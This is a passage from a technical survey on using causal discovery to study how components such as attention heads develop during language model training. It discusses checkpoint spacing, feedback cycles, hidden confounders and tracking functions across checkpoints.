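Studies of saved checkpoints have the advantage of examining the run in which the capability appeared. Intervening during training produces a different run, where other components may take over. Singh and colleagues' network could learn with any one of its second-layer heads, so training without Head 3 would not have stopped the capability from emerging. This does not show that Head 3 contributed nothing in the ordinary run, where it emerged first and was the strongest. Patching a later version of a component into an earlier checkpoint can show what the ordinary run lacked at that point, even if another component could have replaced the patched one.

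Together, the interventions during training support part of a causal graph for how in-context learning develops. Making a previous-token computation available helps the rest of the induction circuit form, which leads to copying from context. Induction heads appear to influence abstractive learning only weakly. However, these conclusions concern a circuit that researchers already understood well, and much of the evidence comes from very small networks.

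Most of the experiments during training also produced too little data for causal discovery. Singh and colleagues mainly recorded how the loss changed under each clamp, and Xu and Honarvar mainly recorded accuracy. Neither group measured every component at every checkpoint.

Şahin and colleagues come closest to providing such measurements. They evaluated both main models every 100 steps, for 199 checkpoints each, and released checkpoints and code. Others could use these to measure the strength of every attention head in both runs and apply a causal discovery method. But two runs with one seed each provide very little data. HAPAX also changes the loss instead of a single head, so the method would have to treat the intervention's targets as unknown.

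## Acyclicity: components that learn from each other

Most causal discovery methods assume that the causal graph is acyclic, meaning it has no loops. Whether this holds for a network in training depends on whether the graph describes a single forward pass, successive training steps, or the components over the whole of training.

### Three graphs of the same network

In a forward pass, information only moves from earlier layers to later ones. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, and each head can pass information to every head in a later layer. The resulting graph has 9,504 possible arrows between heads and no loops. Researchers know this wiring from the architecture, so they can only learn from causal discovery which connections matter for a task.

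The graph of successive training steps has a separate point for each component at each step. The weights at one step determine the gradient, which determines the weights at the next step, so every arrow points forward in time. *Using Time Structure to Estimate Causal Effects* (2025) notes that such a graph can't contain a cycle unless it has arrows within a time step.

A summary graph represents each component's whole history as a single point. Butler, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *One Thing Leads to Another*, point out that summary graphs can have cycles even when the graph over time steps has none. In the model with two weights, the update to a contains b and the update to b contains a, so the summary graph has arrows in both directions. Attention heads also influence each other, because gradients pass back through the later layers.

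*The Case for Time in Causal DAGs* (2025) distinguishes two reasons a graph might be acyclic. The first is that one variable's latest time point precedes the other's earliest, so the later variable can't influence the earlier one. The second is that the variables overlap in time but happen to have no feedback between them, which is a stronger assumption and needs its own justification. Two heads that develop over the same training run overlap in time, and gradient descent creates feedback between them.

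The lagged regression described earlier can cope with this feedback, but its time points are checkpoints, which may be a thousand training steps apart.

### How checkpoint spacing brings the cycle back

Under the update rules of the two-weight model, the change in each weight at a training step depends on the current values of both. If a researcher saves every step, these values are in the data. If they save only every second step, the value of a at step 2 depends on an unsaved value of b:

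a₂ = a₁ + η · b₁(1 − a₁b₁), where b₁ = b₀ + η · a₀(1 − a₀b₀)

Since b₁ contains a₀, a has already influenced itself through b. Over k steps, the rules become

aₖ = a₀ + η · Σ bₛ(1 − aₛbₛ)

bₖ = b₀ + η · Σ aₛ(1 − aₛbₛ)

with both sums running from s = 0 to k − 1. How far each weight moves between two checkpoints therefore depends on the whole course of the other weight in between.

Holding one weight fixed between the checkpoints shows how large this dependence is. In the first 100 steps, a normally rises from 0.500 to 0.700, but it reaches only 0.510 with b fixed at 0.01. Over the same steps, b normally rises from 0.010 to 0.490, but it reaches only 0.450 with a fixed at 0.5. Each weight's growth during the interval affects the other's value at the end, so a graph with one time point per checkpoint needs arrows in both directions between a and b at the same time point.

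The cycle becomes stronger as the spacing grows. While the output ab is small, the factor (1 − ab) is close to 1 and the update rules are nearly linear. The table gives the coefficients from composing k such steps with η = 0.01.

| Steps between checkpoints | Influence of b on a | Influence of a on itself through b |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.005 |
| 100 | 1.169 | 0.535 |

Economists have the same problem with supply and demand, an example from *Learning Linear Cyclic Causal Models with Latent Variables* (Hyttinen, Eberhardt and Hoyer, 2012). Demand in one period affects supply in the next, so there is no cycle over time. But the available figures are usually averages over much longer periods, in which supply and demand seem to influence each other at the same time.

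### A capability that appears between two checkpoints

Suppose a previous-token head develops at step 5,200, an induction head at step 5,450, and the ability to repeat a pattern at step 5,600. With checkpoints at steps 5,000 and 6,000, all three measurements are low at the first checkpoint and high at the second. All six possible orders of these events would produce the same readings. A component that helps only between steps 5,200 and 5,800 would not show up at either checkpoint.

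A lagged model has to predict the values at step 6,000 from those at step 5,000, when little has happened yet, so it may find no arrows. Data from many seeds could reveal small early differences that predict the later values, but the resulting arrows may be false.

Hyttinen, Plis and colleagues (2016), in *Causal Discovery from Subsampled Time Series Data by Constraint Optimization*, give exact rules for what happens when measurements are u steps apart. Their rules assume that influences do not cancel out exactly:

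- An arrow from X to Y appears if the true step-by-step graph has a path of exactly u arrows from X to Y.
- A sign of a hidden common cause appears between X and Y if some variable, possibly X or Y itself, reaches both by paths of the same length, shorter than u.

In the repetition example, let T stand for previous-token attention, I for the induction pattern and R for task performance. If the true graph is T → I → R and each variable also influences its own next value, measuring every second step adds a false arrow from T to R, because the path through I has two arrows. It also produces signs of a hidden common cause between T and I and between I and R, although neither pair has one. A researcher might conclude that the early head helps the capability without going through the induction head.

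For a whole network, the rules can produce a graph that contains every possible arrow. Weights carry over from one step to the next, so every component has an arrow to itself, and a path can repeat that arrow any number of times. If all 144 heads of GPT-2 small influence each other directly or indirectly, there is a path of at most 143 arrows from any head to any other, and repeating a self-arrow can lengthen it to exactly 1,000. With checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, the correct graph would then have all 20,592 possible arrows between different heads, and a researcher could learn only from the arrows' strengths.

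Some methods try to reconstruct the step-by-step graph from widely spaced measurements. Hyttinen, Plis and colleagues search for every graph that could have produced the observed one. For sparse graphs measured every second step, their search could handle about 65 variables within an hour. *Constraint-Based Causal Structure Learning from Undersampled Graphs* (Abavisani, 2022) extended this kind of search to more than 100 variables, even when the number of steps between measurements is unknown. But Hyttinen, Plis and colleagues report from earlier work that several step-by-step graphs can fit equally well, even with unlimited data and a small, known interval.

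*Causal Discovery from Subsampled Time Series with Proxy Variables* (2023) instead uses a variable's later, measured value as a stand-in for its missing earlier values. It can recover the full graph without assuming a particular form for the equations. However, the later value must retain information about the earlier ones, and it may not once a capability has fully developed. In the two-weight model, a and b end at the same values whether the learning rate made the rise fast or slow, so we can learn little about the rise from a late checkpoint.

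### Causal discovery with cycles

Instead of trying to remove the cycle, a researcher can use a method that allows one. Hyttinen, Eberhardt and Hoyer use the linear model

x = Bx + e

The vector x contains the measured variables, the matrix B contains the direct effect of each variable on each other one, and e contains influences from outside. Because x appears on both sides, the model describes a system that has settled. With e fixed, one can start from any values and repeatedly replace x with Bx + e. The values converge if all the eigenvalues of B, which measure how much repeated multiplication by B stretches or shrinks a vector, are smaller than 1 in size. They then reach

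x = (I − B)⁻¹e

where I is the identity matrix. To avoid confusion with the induction pattern, the example below writes the three variables T, I and R in lower case. The numbers are invented:

t = eₜ

i = 0.6t + 0.5r + eᵢ

r = 0.8i + eᵣ

The term 0.5r stands for the influence of task performance on how the induction head develops.

An intervention that clamps t at c replaces the first equation with t = c and leaves the other two unchanged. Raising t by 1 directly raises i by 0.6. That raises r by 0.48, which raises i by a further 0.24, and so on round the loop. The total effect on i is 0.6 × (1 + 0.4 + 0.16 + ...) = 0.6/(1 − 0.4) = 1.0, and the total effect on r is 0.8. Clamping i instead replaces the second equation and breaks the loop, so raising i by 1 raises r by 0.8 and leaves t unchanged.

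The matrix (I − B)⁻¹ contains all of these totals:

| Response of | Push on t | Push on i | Push on r |
|---|---|---|---|
| t | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| i | 1.00 | 1.67 | 0.83 |
| r | 0.80 | 1.33 | 1.67 |

Each column gives the response to an outside push of size 1 with the loop intact. A push on i raises i by 1.67 because the loop amplifies it. Dividing a column by the pushed variable's own response gives the effect of setting that variable one unit higher. For i on r, this effect is 1.33/1.67 = 0.8.

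Causal discovery works in the opposite direction, from measured total effects to the direct effects in B. A total effect is the direct effect plus whatever arrives through the other free variables. For the arrows into r, the two clamping experiments give

0.8 = (direct effect of t) + 1.0 × (direct effect of i)

0.8 = (direct effect of i) + 0 × (direct effect of t)

So i has a direct effect of 0.8 and t has none. The early head improves performance only through the induction head, which we could not tell from the early head's total effect of 0.8.

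The arrows into i are harder to find. Clamping t gives only one equation, 1.0 = (direct effect of t) + 0.8 × (direct effect of r), with two unknowns. Solving it requires an experiment that sets r and leaves i free.

Hyttinen, Eberhardt and Hoyer prove that this requirement is general. Determining all of B requires at least one experiment for every ordered pair of variables (X, Y) that sets X and leaves Y free. If a pair has no such experiment, all the arrows into Y may be uncertain, not just the one from X. The result holds even with hidden common causes.

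Researchers can find the arrows into the task score, which matter most for studying capabilities, if they clamp each candidate head in at least one experiment. But they may be unable to separate the direct influences between heads from those that pass through performance, because they can't easily set the task score.

Clamping heads in groups would reduce the number of experiments. Six groups are enough for 12 heads if each head belongs to a different set of three groups, because then, for any two heads, at least one group contains one but not the other. However, each settled training run provides only one observation, so estimating the effects would require many runs of each experiment, with randomly chosen clamp values.

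A more basic limitation is that data from settled systems cannot reveal a variable's influence on itself. Hyttinen, Eberhardt and Hoyer explain that such self-loops affect how fast a system settles and the path it takes, but not where it settles. When a capability appears, and how abruptly, depends on that speed and path.

### What DCCD-CONF and SCOUT can handle

Real components do not influence each other linearly, and recent methods replace the matrix B with neural networks. *Differentiable Cyclic Causal Discovery Under Unmeasured Confounders* (Sethuraman and Fekri, 2025) introduced DCCD-CONF, which looks for the graph that makes the data most probable, with a penalty for each arrow. The method treats hidden common causes as correlations between the outside influences, and it requires hard interventions with known targets.

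In the main simulations, Sethuraman and Fekri used 10 variables, intervened on each one separately, and drew 500 observations per condition. Increasing the number of cycles from 0 to 8 did not noticeably change accuracy. Errors increased as graphs grew to as many as 80 variables, though DCCD-CONF still made fewer than the alternatives in many cases. With interventions on fewer than three of the 10 variables, it did about as well as the other methods, so its advantage depends on having many interventions.

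Each of the main simulated data sets had 5,500 observations, including those from the condition without interventions. For a neural network, each observation would be a separate training run. Doing 5,500 runs would take about 27 days on a laptop for a model as small as Singh and colleagues' transformer, but would be infeasible for a large model.

Sethuraman and Fekri also tested the method on 61 genes in melanoma cells. Nobody knows the true graph for these genes, so they measured how well each method predicted the results of interventions that weren't used for fitting. DCCD-CONF had the best average score in all three experimental conditions, but its improvement over Hyttinen, Eberhardt and Hoyer's linear method was clearly larger than the variation between trials in only one of them.

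*SCOUT* (Turkoglu, Sethuraman and Fekri, 2026) handles soft interventions with unknown targets but assumes no hidden common causes. With 10 variables and 1,000 observations for each of 10 interventions, it recovered the graph almost perfectly in most settings. It still worked well with up to 70 variables.

SCOUT scored 1.000 (where 1 is perfect) at identifying the targets of interventions that shifted a variable by a constant, but between 0.26 and 0.61 for interventions that changed how a variable responded to its parents. HAPAX, which removes the training signal for copying, is probably closer to the second type, since it changes how heads learn from the rest of the network.

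The simulations described so far also satisfied an assumption that both methods make about the functions linking the variables, namely that they are contractive. A function f is contractive if it brings any two states closer together by at least a fixed proportion:

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − y‖, with L < 1

This guarantees that the system settles at the same point whatever its starting values. Turkoglu and colleagues also tested SCOUT on SERGIO, a simulator of gene activity whose functions need not be contractive. SCOUT did better than the other methods there but did not recover the graph perfectly, and they attribute the errors to this difference in the functions.

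Some methods need no interventions but require other assumptions. *Bayesian Causal Discovery with Cycles and Latent Confounders* (Jin, Lang and colleagues, 2025) assumes that no two cycles share a variable. This is implausible for attention heads, since one head can be in feedback loops with many others.

### Equilibrium during an abrupt change

A network is not at equilibrium in the middle of an abrupt change. In the two-weight model at time 1, after 100 steps, a is growing at a rate of 0.32 per unit of time and b at 0.46, whereas both rates would be zero at equilibrium.

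Treating such a moment as an equilibrium can reverse the sign of an effect. Suppose a researcher clamps a at 0.5 in one run and 1 in another, and measures b over time.

| Time | b when a is 0.5 | b when a is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.450 | 0.636 |
| 2 | 0.793 | 0.866 |
| 3 | 1.060 | 0.951 |
| End | 2.000 | 1.000 |

Early in training, increasing a makes b larger because it speeds up b's learning. By the end, increasing a makes b smaller because the product ab converges to 1. An equilibrium method applied to the final values would give a negative arrow from a to b. That arrow correctly describes how the weights compensate for each other, but not how the capability developed.

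The contraction assumption also fails for much of the change. Consider two copies of the model whose weights differ slightly. One step of gradient descent multiplies the difference by the matrix

| | Difference in a | Difference in b |
|---|---|---|
| **New difference in a** | 1 − ηb² | η(1 − 2ab) |
| **New difference in b** | η(1 − 2ab) | 1 − ηa² |

The largest eigenvalue of this matrix is greater than 1 whenever the output ab is between 0 and ⅓. At the start of training it is about 1.009, so the difference between the copies can grow by 0.9 per cent per step. Contraction therefore fails until the output is a third of the way to its target.

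A plateau before an abrupt rise is not necessarily an equilibrium. In the run where both weights start at 0.01, the output stays low for hundreds of steps, but each weight initially grows by about 1 per cent per step, doubling every 70 steps. A researcher could check a plateau in a real network by changing a component slightly and resuming training. The change would fade at a stable equilibrium but could grow at an unstable plateau.

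The plateau after the rise is more suitable, but the two-weight model fails even there. When training stops changing the weights, the rule for a gives a = 1/b and the rule for b gives b = 1/a. These are the same equation, so any pair of weights with a product of 1 is an equilibrium, and the starting values determine which one the model reaches. Near the endpoint, a small increase in b lowers a by 1.13 times as much, and a small increase in a lowers b by 0.88 times as much. The product of these effects is 1, so (I − B) has no inverse. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (Ni, 2026) explains that a model with feedback needs extra conditions to ensure that a solution exists and is unique, and the two-weight model does not have a unique solution.

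Adding weight decay to the loss, as the penalty ½λ(a² + b²) with λ = 0.01, reduces the product of the two effects to 0.96, so the inverse exists. The weights then move slowly towards equal values. The difference a² − b² halves about every 3,500 steps, whereas without weight decay the output reaches 0.9 in about 240 steps. A network's performance can therefore level off long before its components settle.

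### Choosing between the remedies

Cyclic models are best suited to a late plateau in training, after a researcher has checked that small disturbances fade. They can show which components compensate for each other in the trained network and which ones its performance depends on directly, but not why the capability appeared when it did. *Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data* (2023) notes that methods allowing cycles usually produce less informative graphs than methods that forbid them.

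Same-step arrows keep the time order while allowing for some influence between checkpoints. Butler and colleagues describe one such method, DYNOTEARS, which fits

x(t) = Wᵀx(t) + A₁ᵀx(t − 1) + ... + noise

Here W contains the arrows within a time step and A₁ those from the previous one. To forbid loops within a time step, the method requires

h(W) = Tr(exp(W ∘ W)) − d = 0

where d is the number of variables, W ∘ W is W with every entry squared, exp is the matrix exponential, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries. For two variables with same-step effects w and v on each other, h equals 2cosh(wv) − 2, which is zero only if w or v is zero. The method can therefore include one of the two arrows but not both.

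One same-step arrow may be enough when the influence within an interval runs mostly one way. In the first 100 steps of the two-weight model, the growth of b adds 0.19 to a, while the growth of a adds only 0.04 to b. A same-step arrow from b to a and a lagged arrow from a to b would capture most of this influence. If both weights started at the same value, neither direction would be better. The task score needs same-step arrows from the components in any case, because it depends on their values at the same checkpoint. These arrows create no loop, because the score can affect the components only from the next step onwards.

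For an abrupt capability, denser checkpoints are the best of the three remedies because they recover the order of events, and they are needed only around the change. A researcher could resume training from the last checkpoint before the capability and measure every ten steps, as Baherwani and colleagues did in their separate runs. This would give 100 measurements in a gap of 1,000 steps. Reproducing the original run would require the weights, the optimizer's saved state, and the same data order. Comparing new clamped and unclamped runs would require only that both start from the same state and use the same data.

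Very short intervals also have a disadvantage, because the components change so little between measurements that noise can hide the changes. Butler and colleagues note that moderately wider spacing can make real influences easier to detect. A researcher with dense measurements can analyse them at several spacings, such as every 10, 50 and 200 steps. If an arrow from T to R appears at 200 steps but disappears at 10, while T → I and I → R remain, T probably influences R only through I, and the wider spacing made the influence look direct.

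## Causal sufficiency: hidden causes and the choice of variables

Causal sufficiency fails when an unmeasured variable influences two or more of the measured ones. Biologists can rarely avoid this. For example, Spencer and colleagues recorded 48 proteins, but a cell contains thousands. But researchers who train a neural network can save every weight, activation and batch of text, along with the optimizer's state and the random numbers. These determine the next training step, apart from small rounding differences, so no cause has to go unmeasured.

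Causal discovery cannot use a record of that size, though. A model with 160 million weights has about 480 million numbers per checkpoint, counting the two running averages that the Adam optimizer keeps for each weight. Reducing these to one score per attention head leaves 144 numbers. Anything the scores leave out can act as a hidden cause, even if it is saved on disk. Unlike biologists, researchers studying checkpoints can go back and add a missing variable, but they need to know which omissions matter.

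### Common causes that head scores leave out

| Common cause | How it affects several heads at once |
|---|---|
| Data order | A batch full of repeated phrases trains the previous-token head and the induction head in the same step |
| Learning-rate schedule | The learning rate multiplies the update to every weight |
| Optimizer state | Adam's running averages carry the effect of an unusual batch into later updates of many heads |
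| Embeddings | All heads read a residual stream that starts with the token embeddings |
| Normalisation | Each layer rescales the stream before its heads read it, so one large contribution shrinks the others |
| MLP blocks | Heads read what earlier blocks have written, and gradients reach them through later blocks |

Normalisation can be a hidden common cause, and it is easy to overlook. Suppose the residual stream has length 10, and an MLP block adds a vector of length 10 at right angles to it. The new length is 14.1, so after rescaling to a fixed length, everything written earlier is 29 per cent smaller for every later head. The scores of many heads could then change together even though none of them influenced another.

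Data order can have lasting effects. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Data Teach?*, trained two models with 1.5 billion parameters from the same initial weights on the same 100 billion tokens. At the start of training, the first model received about 1.2 billion tokens of text chosen to train copying, while the second received the same text scattered through training. Matching a query to the right earlier token, one of the steps in an induction circuit, developed sooner in the first model. That model also reached the second's final perplexity, a measure of prediction error, after 82 billion tokens. Perplexity hardly changes so late in training, so a small improvement can produce a lead of this size, and the final perplexities differed by only 0.4 per cent.

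MLP blocks may be the most serious omission. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* examined four tasks in Pythia models and found that two of them, subject-verb agreement and choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, rely mainly on MLP blocks and make little use of attention heads. A graph containing only heads would leave out most of what produces these abilities. Adding GPT-2 small's 12 MLP blocks to its 144 heads enlarges the search only modestly. With up to three parents per variable, the number of possible parent sets rises from 497,785 to 632,867.

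### Two heads that follow the same schedule

Suppose head A's score follows the learning rate immediately, head B's follows it one checkpoint later, and neither head influences the other. The table shows eight pairs of neighbouring checkpoints from one run, in arbitrary units. Each head's score equals the learning rate plus or minus 1.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
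| Learning rate at the earlier checkpoint | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| A at the earlier checkpoint | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| B at the later checkpoint | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

A regression of B on the earlier value of A gives a coefficient of 0.83 and explains 69 per cent of B's variation. If four runs showed this pattern, Spencer and colleagues' formula would give about 34 million times as much support to A being B's parent as to B having no parent. The prior penalty for having 144 candidates is far too small to offset that.

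Detrending means subtracting a smooth curve from each series before the analysis. How well it works depends on how closely the curve fits the schedule.

| Adjustment | Share of B's remaining variation that A explains |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| Subtract a straight line from each series | 69% |
| Subtract a parabola from each series | 19% |
| Add the learning rate as a variable | 0% |

The straight line changes nothing because the learning rate rises and falls by the same amount. The parabola removes most of the shared pattern. Adding the learning rate as a candidate parent solves the problem in this example. Its coefficient is 1, the coefficient of A is 0, and adding A to the parent set makes the set about six times less well supported.

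Detrending can also remove evidence of real influences. If the growth of a previous-token head causes an induction head to grow, both scores rise over time, and that shared rise is much of the evidence for the influence. Adding the schedule to the regression is therefore safer. But if A followed the learning rate exactly, no regression could separate their effects. A linear term would also miss part of the schedule's influence if the heads responded to it nonlinearly.

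With several runs, a researcher can instead give each checkpoint its own constant, which amounts to subtracting the average over all runs at that checkpoint. This removes any additive influence that is the same in every run, however it changes over training and even if nobody recorded it. *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (Günther, Ninad and Runge, 2023) introduces a method based on this idea, called J-PCMCI+. The method can also add a constant for each run, to account for hidden differences between runs that do not change over time, such as the initial weights.

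The checkpoint number determines the learning rate, so the checkpoint constants can explain anything the schedule explains. When both are included, J-PCMCI+ therefore looks for links from the recorded schedule first, then uses the constants to explain what remains.

Günther and colleagues assume that the components do not influence the schedule. This assumption holds for a schedule fixed in advance but not for one that lowers the learning rate when progress stalls. Their method also cannot remove a hidden cause that is itself part of the system, such as an MLP block that develops differently in each run.

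Checkpoint constants are useless with a single run because they would fit every measurement perfectly. *Causal Discovery from Heterogeneous/Nonstationary Data with Independent Changes* (2019) instead adds time as a single variable that stands in for hidden changes. *CDANs* (2023) does the same and calls the underlying assumption pseudo causal sufficiency. This assumption requires the hidden causes to be smooth functions of time, so a sudden switch to a different mix of training data would violate it.

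### Which arrows an intervention protects

Clamping head A cuts the arrows into it. If a researcher also randomly chooses which runs to clamp A in, and at what value, no hidden cause can influence that choice, so any systematic difference between the runs must be an effect of the clamp. Hidden causes therefore can't bias estimates of A's total effect on any other variable, but they can still bias conclusions about arrows between variables that nobody clamped.

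Even an arrow leaving A can come out wrong in a regression with several parents. Suppose that an unmeasured MLP block, H, contributes to heads B and C, and that A contributes only to B:

B = A + H

C = H

Comparing runs with different values of A correctly shows that raising A by 1 raises B by 1 and leaves C unchanged. But a regression that predicts C from both A and B fits perfectly, with C = B − A, and so produces two false arrows, a positive one from B to C and a negative one from A to C. The arrow from B appears because H drives both B and C. The regression also compares runs with the same B, and among those runs a higher A means a lower H, which creates the arrow from A.

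Spencer and colleagues' method uses regressions of this kind. To learn whether A affects C other than through B, a researcher has to clamp heads A and B, which breaks the link between H and B. With enough such experiments, Hyttinen, Eberhardt and Hoyer's cyclic method can recover all the direct effects despite hidden causes. *Disentangling Observed Causal Effects from Latent Confounders using Method of Moments* (2021) also notes that intervening on several variables is important.

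An intervention leaves a recognisable pattern in a pair of variables, A and B. Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *Characterization and Learning of Causal Graphs with Latent Confounders and Post-Treatment Selection* that it can change the distribution of B, the relation between A and B, or both. The last row of the table follows from the same reasoning.

| True relation | Distribution of B after intervening on A | Distribution of B for a given value of A |
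|---|---|---|
| A influences B | Changes | Stays the same |
| A hidden cause influences both | Stays the same | Changes |
| Both of these | Changes | Usually changes |

Discarding runs after the intervention can produce the same pattern as the first row, even when neither head influences the other. Suppose heads A and B each develop in half of all runs, independently, and a model learns the task if it has at least one of them. A researcher keeps only the runs that learned the task. Without a clamp, B is present in two thirds of those runs. With A clamped at zero, B is present in all of them, because every run without B failed and was discarded. This makes it look as if B developed to compensate for the loss of A. Luo and colleagues have a method that can distinguish some of these cases from real causation, but a researcher who controls the training runs can avoid the problem by keeping the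 failed runs in the analysis.

### What methods that allow hidden causes return

Some algorithms do not assume causal sufficiency. Instead of a single graph with ordinary arrows, they return links with several kinds of ending:

| Link | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A → B | A influences B, directly or through other variables, though a hidden cause may also connect them |
| A ↔ B | Neither influences the other, so a hidden cause must connect them |
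| A ∘→ B | B does not influence A, but A may influence B or a hidden cause may explain the link |

Time order places the arrowhead at the later variable but doesn't determine the mark at the other end. If the earlier example omitted the learning rate, such a method might well return A ∘→ B. That result would be correct, but it would not show whether A causes B.

Another variable can sometimes help determine whether A influences B or a hidden cause influences both. If something influences A but is unrelated to B, then A probably does not influence B. A record of which runs had A clamped is ideal for this, and CAnDOIT, described earlier, adds such a variable to the data. Without interventions, many links stay undecided because graphs with and without the hidden cause fit the data equally well.

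These algorithms also miss many real links in time series. *High-recall causal discovery for autocorrelated time series with latent confounders* (Gerhardus and Runge, 2020) traces the problem to variables that change slowly. The algorithms delete a link whenever two variables seem unrelated after accounting for some set of other variables. When each variable depends mostly on its own past, the remaining relation can be too weak to detect. In one simulation with 500 time points, a standard method missed a true link from one step earlier and reported a false link from two steps earlier. In most repetitions, it also failed to find the hidden common cause.

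The LPCMCI algorithm finds more true links by accounting for the parents it has already identified, which removes some of the unrelated variation. Component scores also change slowly from one checkpoint to the next, so the same problem probably applies.

According to the survey *Causal Discovery from Temporal Data* (2023), most methods for time series have no straightforward way to handle hidden causes. Methods that do have one don't always give better results. In *TCD-Arena* (2026), Stein, Penzel and colleagues tested ten methods on simulated data that violated their assumptions in 33 ways. They simulated two forms of hidden cause. One was noise that affected several variables at the same step, much as a batch of text does. The other was a variable that, like an MLP block, both influenced the rest and responded to them. They deleted this variable before the analysis.

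Each method's score was its number of errors divided by the number of true arrows, so a perfect graph scores 0 and an empty one scores 1. For lagged arrows, SVAR-RFCI, the method that allows hidden causes, averaged 0.517. The best single method averaged 0.408, a simple regression on past values averaged 0.424, and plain correlations averaged 0.582.

These averages cover all 33 violations, most of which do not involve hidden causes, so they do not show that SVAR-RFCI is worse when hidden causes are the main problem. The scores also use the best possible threshold for including an arrow, which nobody would know in practice. Averaging the graphs from all ten methods gave 0.387, better than any single method. A researcher could therefore run several methods and put more trust in the arrows they agree on.

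### Functions that move between heads

Everything so far assumes that a variable such as "head A" means the same thing at every checkpoint. But a head may perform several functions, and clamping it removes all of them, so the result doesn't show which one mattered. Several heads may also share one function, and if a researcher measures only one of them, the others become hidden causes.

A function can also move from one head to another during training. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* followed individual heads in the 160-million-parameter Pythia model. Head 6 in layer 4 began copying names to the output after about 4 billion tokens, near step 1,900, and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion, near step 14,300. Another head specialised in successors, such as "Friday" after "Thursday". It lost this behaviour late in training, just as a head in the last layer gained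 more of it.

The model's performance stayed stable throughout, as did its overall procedure for choosing the right name in sentences like the one about Mary and John. At each checkpoint, the researchers identified the relevant heads again and compared the effect of ablating them with that of ablating everything that could have played the same part. The heads that directly raise the right name's score or lower the wrong one's accounted for more than 70 per cent of the latter effect. Of the four tasks, this was the only one they tested for stability in this way.

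Functions may also move while a circuit is still forming, which matters more for explaining emergence. *What Should Data Teach?* measures how well each head performs three roles: attending to the previous token, matching a query to the right earlier token, and copying the result to the output. For matching, the score of head h is

Bₕ = αₕ(q, v⁺) − αₕ(q, v⁻)

where αₕ is the attention that the head pays from the query position q to the correct position v⁺ or to a decoy v⁻. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, none of the highest-ranked heads at 0.3 billion tokens was among the top eight at the end of training, although the model could still perform all three roles. The choice of heads also affected the comparison with the reordered run. When the researchers tracked a fixed set of heads, chosen at 0.8 billion tokens, the reordered run was ahead in matching early on, but its lead at the end of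 training disappeared.

Some of this movement could come from the search for heads rather than from the model. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models, some with common words and others with rare ones. The circuits contained different connections, even when the researchers repeated the search under the same conditions. Yet they worked about equally well on common and rare words. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most conditions recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance.

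A different list of heads at a later checkpoint is therefore weak evidence that the function has moved. Repeating the search at the same checkpoint with different prompts would show how much the list varies by chance. The handover between the successor heads is better evidence, because the researchers measured the same heads at many checkpoints and saw one head's score fall as the other's rose.

Using the same heads does not guarantee the same function either. In *Latent Assembly*, Chen, Zhang and Feng (2026) tested this on small transformers they had compiled from known programs, so they knew the right answers. They paired up twelve examples of operations, such as reversing a sequence or shifting it by two places, and a classifier judged from the overlap in attention heads whether the two operations in each pair were the same. It was right for only 33 of the 66 pairs.

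The classifier did worse than it would have done by always answering "different". At most 12 of the 66 pairs can have been the same operation, so that answer would have been right at least 54 times. At least 21 of the classifier's mistakes must have been pairs of different operations that it judged to be the same.

Comparing the operations by what they did gave the right answer in all 66 cases. For each pair, the researchers fitted one linear map from the model's state before the operation to its state afterwards, and checked whether it predicted new examples as well as two separate maps did. For matching operations, sharing a map added no error. Compiled transformers are much simpler than trained ones, so the gap may be smaller in a language model.

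### Heads, features and roles as variables

A researcher who wants variables that keep their meaning across checkpoints has three main options, each with its own assumption.

| Variable | What stays the same across checkpoints | What the researcher has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Attention head | Its place in the network | The head keeps the same function |
| Crosscoder feature | The inputs on which it is active | The same pattern of activity is the same variable, even if its direction changes |
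| Functional role | The test that measures it | The test captures the right function, and it does not matter which heads perform it |

A crosscoder is a small network that finds features common to several checkpoints. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-training*, trained crosscoders on 32 of Pythia's checkpoints. For an input x, the crosscoder combines the activations aₜ(x) from all checkpoints into one list of features, f(x). It then reconstructs each checkpoint's activations separately:

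f(x) = σ(Σ Eₜaₜ(x) + b)

âₜ(x) = Dₜf(x) + dₜ

The matrices Eₜ and Dₜ and the constants b and dₜ are learned, and σ is a function that sets most features to zero. Each column of Dₜ is the direction of one feature at checkpoint t, and the column's length measures the feature's strength there. A penalty shrinks that length towards zero at checkpoints where the feature does not help. The lengths across checkpoints form a time series for each feature.

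This method can follow a feature whose direction changes. Most features' directions after step 1,000 were nearly at right angles to their directions before it, so a researcher tracking a fixed direction would have lost the feature there. But the feature that contributes most to a task can still change. For sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", three features alternated as the largest contributor to choosing the right verb form.

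Features can also appear at different points in training than the corresponding heads. In the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, features that respond to the previous token appeared mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000, and induction features between steps 10,000 and 100,000. In most of the smaller Pythia models, induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens, or about step 1,000. A causal graph could therefore place "induction" before or after another ability depending on which variable represents it.

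Crosscoders also create problems for causal discovery. Ge and colleagues analysed only one layer per model, and the features leave part of the activations unexplained, which creates new hidden causes. Their largest crosscoder had 98,304 features, far too many for causal discovery from 32 time points. Because a crosscoder fits all checkpoints together, a feature's measured strength at step 1,000 depends partly on activations from step 143,000, so an analysis that relies on time order would use information from the future. Comparing clamped and unclamped runs would also require fitting a single crosscoder to all of them, or the features might not match.

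Roles are easier to interpret and much fewer. A researcher can measure a role by adding up all heads' scores for it, and the total stays meaningful when one head takes over from another. However, the total may not reflect the role's effect on the output. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, the total successor score eventually fell while performance on the related task did not. The researchers suggest that fewer heads may have been performing the role, each with a larger effect.

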